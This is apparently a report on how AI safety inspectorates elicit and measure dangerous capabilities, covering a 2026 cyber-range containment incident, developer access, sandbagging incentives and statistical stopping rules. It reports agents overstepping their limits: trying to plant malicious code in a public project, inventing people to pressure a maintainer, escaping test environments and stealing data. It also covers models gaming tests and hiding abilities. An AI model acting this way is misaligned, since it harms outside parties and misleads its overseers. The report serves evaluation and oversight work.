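*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that its researchers discovered a major bug in a scaffold only after they had finished testing the agent, so they had to discard the results. Scanning the first few dozen transcripts before paying for the rest would catch many such problems. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the transcript, while leaving the final judgement to a person.

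### AISI's incident in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, to compare a new range with an existing one. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as is common in tests of maximum capability.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

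On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Over the following days, they read all 122 runs with help from automated scanners and counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They have found no resulting harm, but acknowledge that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

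AISI published its account in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

The agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and mistakes in the test made this harder. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. A similar mistake had come up in AISI's work on cheating, when a model given an accidentally impossible task tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. But some agents in the July incident misbehaved even with correct instructions. Those instructions did not forbid deceiving people, because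 AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

The incident shows that such behaviour can happen, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5 and some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online. Repeated simulations measure frequency better, and AISI has begun to run them. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

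The incident also doesn't show that expert-led tests are safer. Specialists designed this test, and nobody ran the same challenge with a person directing the agent. Having a person approve every action, as a researcher did when AISI searched its own platform for security flaws, could have stopped the attack early but would have made 122 long runs impractical. Error rates are also difficult to compare because experts working by hand rarely leave a complete log.

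### Realistic tests and containment

Other organisations had similar incidents that summer. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that during one evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, broke into another company's servers and stole confidential information. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluation partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was left on by mistake in some of its environments, which led models to attack real systems.

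Cutting off the internet completely would prevent many of these attacks, but it would also remove something real attackers have. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that measuring a model's capability requires conditions as close as possible to the actual threat. Lahav and others suggest controlled access to realistic online environments, which may include the internet.

Internet access can also raise scores without improving elicitation, as when the models in Liu and Han's early runs downloaded the published fixes. A tester could run the same tasks with and without access, then read the transcripts to see whether the improvement came from useful tools or copied answers. None of these incident reports shows how much real capability open access adds, so it is hard to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

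Evaluators have options between full internet access and none. In the 2025 case study, agents could reach only websites on an approved list. AISI used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations at the time of the incident, and now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Evaluators could also copy the tools an attacker would want into the test environment in advance, but they would have to guess correctly what the agent will need.

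More realistic tests still need more security work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, limiting its permissions, rehearsing an emergency shutdown and keeping people in charge. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The same precautions would apply to an inspectorate's automated testing agent, which needs broad permissions to change scaffolds and start new runs.

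Fast detection is particularly important. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. OpenAI now aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, said that detection after the fact would not be enough. Live monitoring that can block an action needs people available whenever tests run, including at night, which makes supervision more expensive.

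Containment failures also delay testing. AISI's riskiest tests stopped for about two months, and Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks. A pause that long could take up all the time an inspectorate has to assess a new model. Running most tests offline would be safer, with internet access kept for the few cases where an offline score falls just below a capability limit. An inspectorate without security staff could run only the offline tests, and would have to treat their scores as a minimum for what an attacker with internet access could get from the model.

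## What developers know that outside testers do not

Even with secure test systems, an inspectorate would start out knowing much less about a model than its developer, which has had the model and its earlier versions since training began. In that time, the developer's staff learn which prompts, tools and settings work. Most of this knowledge helps them raise a model's score, but some of it helps them recognize when a score was too high.

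### How each advantage affects a score

The time available limits which methods a tester can use. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, automated tests took a few days but gave low confidence that they had found a model's most advanced capabilities. Manual elicitation with some expert red teaming took one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming could take several weeks. An evaluator who gets a model a few days before release may have to rely on the methods that elicit the least capability.

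The model may also be unfinished. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports a substantial gap in ability between the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI first tested and the final version. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on similar models available earlier, which would allow more time but could create more such gaps.

AISI also wants a "helpful-only" version of each model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off safeguards. Switching off the filters around a model isn't enough if the model itself still refuses, as GPT-5.5 did in SecureBio's tests. Refusals can also limit a score. SecureBio notes that the earlier GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. If refusals counted as wrong answers, it could not have scored above 65%, even if it could have answered every question correctly.

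Fine-tuning, which AISI also asks for, can make the biggest difference, as the results for gpt-oss and the password-locked coding models show.

A model's full written reasoning helps a tester work out why an attempt failed, for instance because the model misread the task. It can also reveal cheating, and detecting cheating usually lowers the score. But the reasoning can be hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports on work by Apollo Research, a safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may notice tests less often, or only mention them less often.

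Developers also build scaffolds and models to work together. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3 as optimised for coding tasks in Codex or similar environments. Using the developer's scaffold more than doubled GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score when it had to train other models, but made no significant difference in METR's software tests. Trying the developer's scaffold is therefore a sensible precaution, and it takes little effort if the developer explains how to set it up.

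Knowing the training data mostly helps a developer correct scores that are too high. The developer can search the data for a benchmark's questions and answers, while outsiders usually know only roughly what the data contained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists public internet material, information from partners, and information that users and human trainers provide or generate. An outsider can't tell from such a list whether the model has seen a particular test, so the best protection is to write new tasks.

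A developer knows from earlier versions' results what score to expect. If a new model does worse than its predecessor, the cause may be a broken tool or a bad prompt, and the developer knows to look for one. AISI asks developers for their internal results partly for this reason. Developers also have records of how their staff use a model, which can reveal abilities that no benchmark covers.

### Access in recent assessments

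Outside testers have recently gained some of these advantages. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research with about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* a week after the model's release.

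The table gives the terms of these assessments. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Assessment | Time | Safeguards | Fine-tuning | Full reasoning visible | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 8 days | Biology filter off, but the model still refused some tasks | — | — | — |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | — | Final version and a "railfree" version | Not on METR's list | Yes | Had to approve the report |
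| Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol | Early access | — | — | — | — |
| METR, four developers | About a month | — | — | Yes | — |
| METR, Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | — | — | — | Could redact non-public information |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Results 7 days after release | On, but did not block hacking tasks | Weights not yet public | — | — |

METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol is unusually clear. It includes the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without safeguards. It does not include fine-tuning access, which AISI had called for almost two years earlier.

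Developers have loosened their control over publication somewhat. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review, but warned that the public should not treat such an evaluation as robust oversight. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

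In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about its systems. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic has already required redaction of most of METR's key evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research, so the arrangement informs the evaluators more than it informs everyone else.

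### What developers' reports leave out

Anyone without such access has to rely on the reports that developers publish with their models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what these reports should include about chemical and biological benchmarks. Three of its 28 criteria concern elicitation. A report should state:

- the exact version of the model tested
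- which safeguards were active, and how the testers adapted their elicitation to them
- the elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

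These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so a typical report probably left out more. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. It came out after the reports, so the developers could not have been following it. STREAM also judges only the reporting, and a developer could test a model thoroughly but describe the work badly, or the reverse.

Reed and colleagues give an example of why the details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. This suggested no progress. When SecureBio required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after OpenAI's report.

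Reporting seems to have improved in some ways in 2026. OpenAI's first system card for GPT-5.6 shows results as a curve across levels of effort instead of a single score. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 discloses which version its specialists tested and how this might have affected their ratings. However, most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked in June gave no token limit. Nobody seems to have repeated Reed and colleagues' comparison using 2026 reports, so it isn't clear whether developers now describe their elicitation more fully.

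### What outsiders can add

Developers do not always get the most out of their own models. Google's Project Zero used its knowledge of security research to far exceed Meta's published result on one class of security task, without needing secret information about the models.

Governments can also know more than a developer about the people who might misuse a model. AISI points out that working out in detail how a model could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and methods. Without it, a developer might thoroughly test the wrong task. Outsiders who test several companies' models can also take a method that worked on one model and try it on the others, while each company's staff learn mostly from their own models.

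A developer usually knows better than outside testers how to get its model to perform a task, even when the testers know better which tasks to test. An inspectorate with excellent specialists would still benefit from the developer's advice on prompts and settings.

### Kimi K3 and open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune it, remove its refusals and test it for as long as they like, just as the developer can. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results between those dates, before the weights were public, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests.

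On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The leading models did so on 20 flaws on average.

Refusals probably don't explain the gap, because the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards and Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Weak elicitation could explain part of it. AISI had recently tested two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it did no elicitation specific to those models and probably underestimated them slightly. If the institutes treated Kimi K3 the same way, its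 scores are probably somewhat low too. A slight underestimate would not account for 0 exploits against 20, but a scaffold poorly suited to the model could have lowered its scores by more than that.

Two institutes testing the same open-weight model reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on its narrow tasks, but put GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5 on its cyber ranges. The measurements are therefore fairly consistent, but both institutes could have missed the same abilities.

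Open-weight models are also cheap enough for testers to try many set-ups. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A tester could try about 70 variations with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus attempt.

Ideally, testers would run the weights on their own computers. When Anzen Research audited Kimi K3's behaviour, it found that its results on misalignment and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations. Some of its results on refusals and knowledge partly measured the hosting company's filters instead of the model. Even with the weights, outsiders do not know what was in the training data or which settings the developer found to work best.

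### The incentive to elicit too little

A developer would gain from a low score under an agreement that restricts models above a capability limit, and would not have to falsify anything to get one. The same would be true of a government that wanted its country's companies to keep the model in use.

Suppose the limit on some test is 50%, and a model would score 41%, 44%, 48%, 53% and 57% with five reasonable set-ups. A developer that tried them in that order and stopped after three could truthfully report a best score of 48%, without knowing that the model could exceed the limit. An inspector would find it very hard to tell whether the developer had stopped to save money or to avoid a higher score.

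Companies already have this kind of freedom on ordinary benchmarks, where they gain from high scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some companies have tested several variants of a model in ways that overfit particular benchmarks. They also warn that reporting results only with safeguards switched on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past the safeguards. They cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning.

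The evaluator's incentives also matter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies supply access and tokens. A developer could withhold these from an evaluator whose results it disliked.

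A rival state has the opposite incentive. It might want inspectors to train a model so closely on the test questions that the score rises above the limit without any real gain in ability. Final tasks that neither the developer nor the rival has seen would limit both kinds of manipulation.

### Ways to reduce the developer's advantage

The easiest remedy is for developers to disclose the best elicitation method they know, including the prompts, scaffold, settings and token budget. Inspectors, or an automated testing agent, could then run it on new tasks. OpenAI's Codex guide for outside assessors is a small step towards this. Where publication would help attackers or competitors, a developer could give the details only to the inspectorate. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for public reports, in which an independent body sees the sensitive details and publishes a statement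 confirming that it has seen them.

Rerunning the method would show that it works, but wouldn't rule out that the developer has a better one. Inspectors could check the developer's internal test records for higher scores, but they would still miss methods the developer had deliberately avoided trying.

Alternatively, the developer's engineers could run the tests while inspectors watch. This would make use of skills that are hard to write down and keep the model inside the company. The inspectors could check which model the engineers used and how much computing they used, but not whether they were trying hard. The inspectorate could compare the engineers' score with its own agent's score on the same tasks. If the agent did better despite knowing much less about the model, the engineers' score would be a poor guide to the model's ability.

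Fine-tuning on the developer's premises depends least on the developer's goodwill. Inspectors would train a copy of the model on the developer's computers, so the weights would stay there. This could overcome refusals and some kinds of sandbagging. The inspectorate would need demonstrations to train on and people or agents who can fine-tune large models. It would also have to protect or delete the fine-tuned copy, which could be more dangerous than the original.

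Evaluators who work inside an AI company for months can learn things they would miss on a short visit. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training and speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information they should receive. A small inspectorate also could not give every developer as much staff time as METR spent at Anthropic.

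For most models, inspectors would do best to start with the developer's disclosures and check them against internal test records. This takes few resources and gives inspectors much of what the developer has learned. They should then fine-tune the models that score just below a limit, because a developer gains most from stopping elicitation early on those models.

Any test on a developer's computers could also reveal the inspectors' tasks to the company, which could train its next model to do well or badly on them. AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. Inspectors who could not verify such a guarantee would have to write new tasks for each visit.

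## How to decide that further elicitation is not worth it

A developer that gains from a low score can stop testing whenever it suits, so an inspectorate should choose its stopping rule before the tests begin. The rule has to cover two problems. A score can be imprecise because the tester made too few attempts, which repeating the test fixes. Even a precise score can be too low because a better prompt, tool or training method would have raised it, and only a change of method can show this.

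### When a score is precise enough

Most evaluations repeat every task a fixed number of times, even after the results have become clear. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, free software from AISI that decides during a test whether to keep repeating. It relies on credible intervals. A 97% credible interval is a range that has a 97% probability of containing the true success rate, given the results so far and the assumptions of the statistical model. The procedure works like this:

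1. Run the tasks in random order, so that the early results don't come mostly from easy or hard ones.
2. As results come in, calculate a credible interval for each task from the repeated attempts at it.
3. Calculate another interval for the whole group of tasks, usually one model's results on one benchmark. The calculation lets tasks inform one another's estimates, because some will have far more attempts than others.
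4. Stop repeating a task, or stop testing the group, once its interval is narrower than a target. The tester chooses the target. Pilditch used 5 percentage points, or 2.5 points either side of the estimate.
5. Also stop if the interval has almost ceased to narrow. The software fits a line to the recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and not getting steeper.
6. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, multiply the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and make the slope test five times stricter. This allows more time for a rare success to appear.

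If neither stopping rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

Pilditch tried this on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 tasks and ten attempts per task. The software would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full tests' scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 points at most. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) also cut the cost of testing models on a public leaderboard by 80% when they accepted an interval 2.5 points wide.

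Stopping early saves fewer attempts in long agent tests. Pilditch's pass-or-fail tests still needed roughly 320 to 820 attempts each, while five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks total only 355. The trial also did not test the extra caution for rare successes, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, although Pilditch checked that feature separately. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An inspectorate should therefore want a wider margin when a score is close to a limit.

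AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the software on finished tests, then letting it report when it would have stopped, and only then letting it stop a live test. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the testing platform logs every attempt it skips and can record the reason. Inspectors could use this log to check why a developer's test ended early.

None of this can show that a score is too low. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test because of refusals. Repeating the test would have produced more zeros, and the interval would have narrowed around zero until the software stopped. The extra caution would only have delayed the stop. The software can still help indirectly, because a tester who saves 80% of the attempts can try five set-ups with the number of attempts otherwise needed for one.

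### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task. The chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The tester will therefore usually see no success at all. The same reasoning in reverse gives the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n attempts have all failed:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

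For ten attempts this is about 26%, so a model that failed ten times might still succeed in one attempt out of four.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |

A 5% success rate is serious if an attacker can keep trying, because 59 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. An attempt by an Opus model on AISI's ranges costs about $85, so a tester could make 59 attempts for about $5,000.

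This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that the method stays the same. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task requires, 299 failures reveal little more than one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why a better method is often worth more than extra attempts. After n failures, the odds that a model is dangerous change by this factor:

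Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is the chance if its risk is acceptable. With 520 fixed prompts, a q₁ of 0.1% and a q₀ of 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 if every prompt fails, which lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by only 23%. With a method that succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones, a single failure gives a Λ of 0.11. It would take about 4,400 failed fixed prompts to match that.

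These rates are illustrative, and testers rarely know the real ones. An inspectorate could estimate q₁ by running its method on password-locked models with a known hidden ability, and q₀ by running it on models that lack the ability. The estimates would be reliable only to the extent that those models resemble the one under test.

### Stopping when more tokens bring no new tasks

It is harder to tell whether a better method exists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear end. Testers could aim to put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, but the paper says this is probably excessive and leaves the question open. Evaluators can still choose among several practical rules for when to stop, though each fails in a different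 way.

The easiest to automate uses the capability curve. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, or cap:

growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth in the score is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as weak. If a score rises from 60.0% at 25 million tokens to 60.2% at 50 million, growth is about 0.7 and the tester could stop. If it rises to 62%, growth is about 6.6 and the tester should continue. By this measure, all ten models that AISI ran on its hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

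A few newly solved tasks can barely change the average, and one of them may be the dangerous one. AISI's proposed "minimum informative budget" addresses this because it depends on whether the model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. AISI is still working out the details. A simple version would be to double the budget until two doublings in a row produce no newly solved tasks.

That rule depends on what counts as solving a task. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as reached only if at least two of five runs solve it, which excludes lucky successes. But a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run would meet this standard only 26% of the time, and a model with a 5% chance would meet it about 2% of the time. The standard makes sense for comparing generations of models, but for a dangerous ability, a single success should count once someone has checked that it was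 genuine.

A plateau also depends on the elicitation method, not just the model. On HealthBench, larger token budgets made almost no difference, but letting models submit revised answers raised the share of good results by 14 points. Changing the agent can have a bigger effect. Project Zero did this and raised the success rate on one class of security task from Meta's 5% to 100%. A tester who saw results level off at 5% would have stopped well before finding that improvement.

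In *When Agents Slow Down*, long runs eventually lost their advantage over separate attempts that used the same total number of tokens. When one long run stops improving, the tester should therefore start some fresh ones before concluding that more tokens won't help.

An inspectorate that chooses the stopping point after looking at the whole curve may also be misled, because some points will look flat by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate that one standard design needs 192,000 answers to 100 questions to certify scores at 64 budgets to within about 3 points. They also show that returning to the same questions can greatly reduce this number, since most of the variation at large budgets is between questions. Because 192,000 long agent runs would be impractical, an inspectorate should choose three or four budgets in advance and test each one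 properly.

### Stopping after a series of failed ideas

A tester can instead count ideas, such as a new prompt, a different scaffold or another way of training the model, and stop after k of them in a row bring no measurable improvement. If a fraction q of the untried ideas would work, the chance of missing all of them is:

(1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5% and k at 10, this is 60%. The rule would therefore usually stop too early when good ideas are rare, and the tester doesn't know how rare they are.

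Ideas are also not random draws, because an automated testing agent can easily produce ten versions of the same prompt. Anthropic's automated researchers settled on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points. The rule should therefore require several kinds of method to fail, including at least one fine-tuning attempt where access allows it. Each trial also has to be large enough to detect an improvement, since a useful idea could easily look like a failure on 50 tasks.

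Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a search has not yet found. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, comes from counting species:

chance that the next attempt reveals something new ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next attempt reveals something new is about f₁/n, where n is the number of attempts and f₁ is the number of different findings that have appeared exactly once. If an agent attacks a practice network 200 times and six of the weaknesses it exploits appear only once, that chance is about 6/200, or 3%.

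A tester who checks after every attempt how likely a new kind of failure is, and stops as soon as the estimate looks low, will sometimes stop because of luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often the tester checks it. When they tried it on records of coding agents, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the probability was below 10%.

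Letting an imperfect automated judge label most of the sessions cut the number of verified labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. An agent could therefore do most of an inspectorate's labelling, as long as someone supplied a reliable sample of correct labels and the extra runs were affordable.

The estimate also depends on how the tester groups findings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same estimate and notes that counting paraphrases as separate findings makes the estimate of what remains too high. It also forecasts later results from early ones and checks the forecast against later samples. Testers could do the same with their own records to see whether their estimates are reliable.

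The estimate's main limitation for elicitation is that it covers only more attempts of the same kind. Li and colleagues require attempts that represent a known range of tasks, and a new tool changes what an attempt can achieve. Their method also treats all new findings as equally important, so a 3% chance of something trivial counts the same as a 3% chance of something catastrophic.

### Stopping when independent teams agree

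Another approach is to have two teams test the same model separately and stop if they get similar results. Comparing which tasks each team solved is more informative than comparing their scores. Ecologists use a simple formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two surveys, and it applies here too:

estimated number of solvable tasks = (solved by A × solved by B) / solved by both

If team A gets the model to solve 30 tasks, team B gets it to solve 28, and 25 of these are the same, the estimated total number of tasks the model can solve is 30 × 28 / 25 = 33.6. Between them, the teams have already got it to solve 33, so there seems to be little left to find.

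The formula assumes that whether one team succeeds on a task is unrelated to whether the other does. In practice, both teams will find the same tasks easy, and both will fail on any task that needs a tool neither of them has, so the estimate will be too low. Two agents built on the same model are especially likely to fail on the same tasks, and so are two teams that have read the same papers.

An inspectorate would learn more by making the teams different. One could rely on fine-tuning and the other on scaffolds, or one could be an agent and the other a group of specialists with their own agents. Once both finish, each team should receive the other's method and try to improve on it. If neither can, their agreement is much better evidence. This takes a lot of expert time, so it suits only the few models for which the answer matters most.

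### Stopping when no plausible gain would cross the limit

An inspectorate doesn't always need to know a model's best score. It may need to know only whether the score could exceed a limit. It can stop if:

s + e + g < L

Inspectors can stop when the best score so far, plus a margin for sampling error and the largest gain that further elicitation could plausibly bring, is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 60%, the margin is 5 points and the largest plausible gain is 15 points. The inspectors can stop if a model scores 30%, because it could reach 50%, but they should continue if it scores 45%, because it could reach 65%.

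They can also stop if s − e is already above L. More elicitation would not bring the model under the limit, so they only have to rule out cheating and overfitting.

Choosing g is difficult. Inspectors could re-test older models with current methods and record how far each score has risen since the original test. But setting g to the largest rise can make the rule useless. Petrov and Volkov's group reached 92% on a benchmark with a published score of 40%, a gain of 52 points. With g at 52, the inspectors in the example could stop only for models scoring below 3%. They need separate estimates for each domain, based on tests that began with similarly thorough elicitation. Even then, a new method could bring a larger gain than any before it.

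*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) takes a related approach, setting cautious thresholds to allow for what elicitation has missed. It also recommends documenting the elicitation and having independent reviewers read the report and transcripts. The size of the margin an agreement should require is partly a legal and political choice. The calculation is quick, so an inspectorate could do it first and keep its second teams for models that might cross the limit.

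### METR's guidelines from 2024

METR (2024) published the most detailed procedure for deciding when to stop. It dates from March 2024, and no later version seems to have appeared. Testers tune the model on one set of tasks, then measure it on another. They sort failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
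- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

Testers can stop tuning once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and addressed either every major type of failure or, if new causes keep appearing, the five most important causes. They then run the final tasks, fix any remaining spurious failures or count them as successes, and leave the real failures alone.

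The second condition is weak because the guidelines allow testers to stop when every repair exposes another kind of failure, and at that point the model may still have a lot of unused ability. METR partly compensates by requiring testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score. METR does not ask testers to prove that no better method exists, because one of 100 untried strategies might produce a large gain within a week.

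METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers may also overestimate a model if they wrongly treat failures as spurious. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

Some of the advice still applies. In 2025, refusals spoiled AISI's results for one model, which is the kind of failure METR wanted testers to fix. The accompanying protocol, also from METR (2024), has a useful rule for uncertain results that prevents developers from benefiting from an imprecise test. If the 95% confidence interval includes the limit, testers must either repeat the tasks until the whole interval is below it, with a correction for checking repeatedly, or treat the model as above the limit.

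The protocol's token budgets are also larger than most current ones. The recommended minimum is twice the cost of a person's labour on the task. For a 20-hour task at $150 an hour, that is $6,000 per attempt, about 70 times the cost of a 100-million-token Opus attempt on one of AISI's ranges.

### Can an agent apply the rules alone?

An agent can easily apply the rules for precision, since they need only scores and a fixed formula. It can also calculate growth at the cap, count failed ideas and keep records. METR defines a spurious failure partly as one that a person without specialist knowledge could spot, and it expected that GPT-4 could learn to spot them too. But both AI scanners that Mohl and colleagues later tested missed many confirmed tool failures, so an agent's claim that it has fixed every spurious failure needs a human check.

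Overfitting can make any of these rules give the wrong answer. Suppose two rounds of tuning raise an agent's score on its tuning tasks from 65% to 90%, while its score on separate tasks falls from 55% to 54%. A rule based on the tuning score would keep the agent working even though it was no longer eliciting anything useful. Such a rule can also stop an agent too early, as it would have in AppSci-Bench, where agents got near-perfect scores on their own small tests.

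Checking the final tasks after every round doesn't solve this, because the agent would then be tuning to those tasks as well. The stopping decision needs its own set, which makes three in all:

1. **Tuning tasks**, which the agent can study and train on as much as it likes.
2. **Stopping tasks**, which the inspectorate runs after each round to see whether the improvement carries over.
3. **Final tasks**, which the inspectorate runs once, after the agent has stopped.

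METR recommends a similar division, with extra training tasks so that testers don't overfit the set they use to judge progress. The inspectorate could tell the agent only whether to continue, since a full score would give it more information to exploit. Even so, the stopping tasks will become unreliable if the agent goes through many rounds, and the inspectorate will have to replace them.

METR also gives some warning signs. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones suggests overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. Testers can then try an earlier, less closely tuned version to see whether it does better on new tasks. If repeated runs of one task give very different results, the task or the set-up may be faulty.

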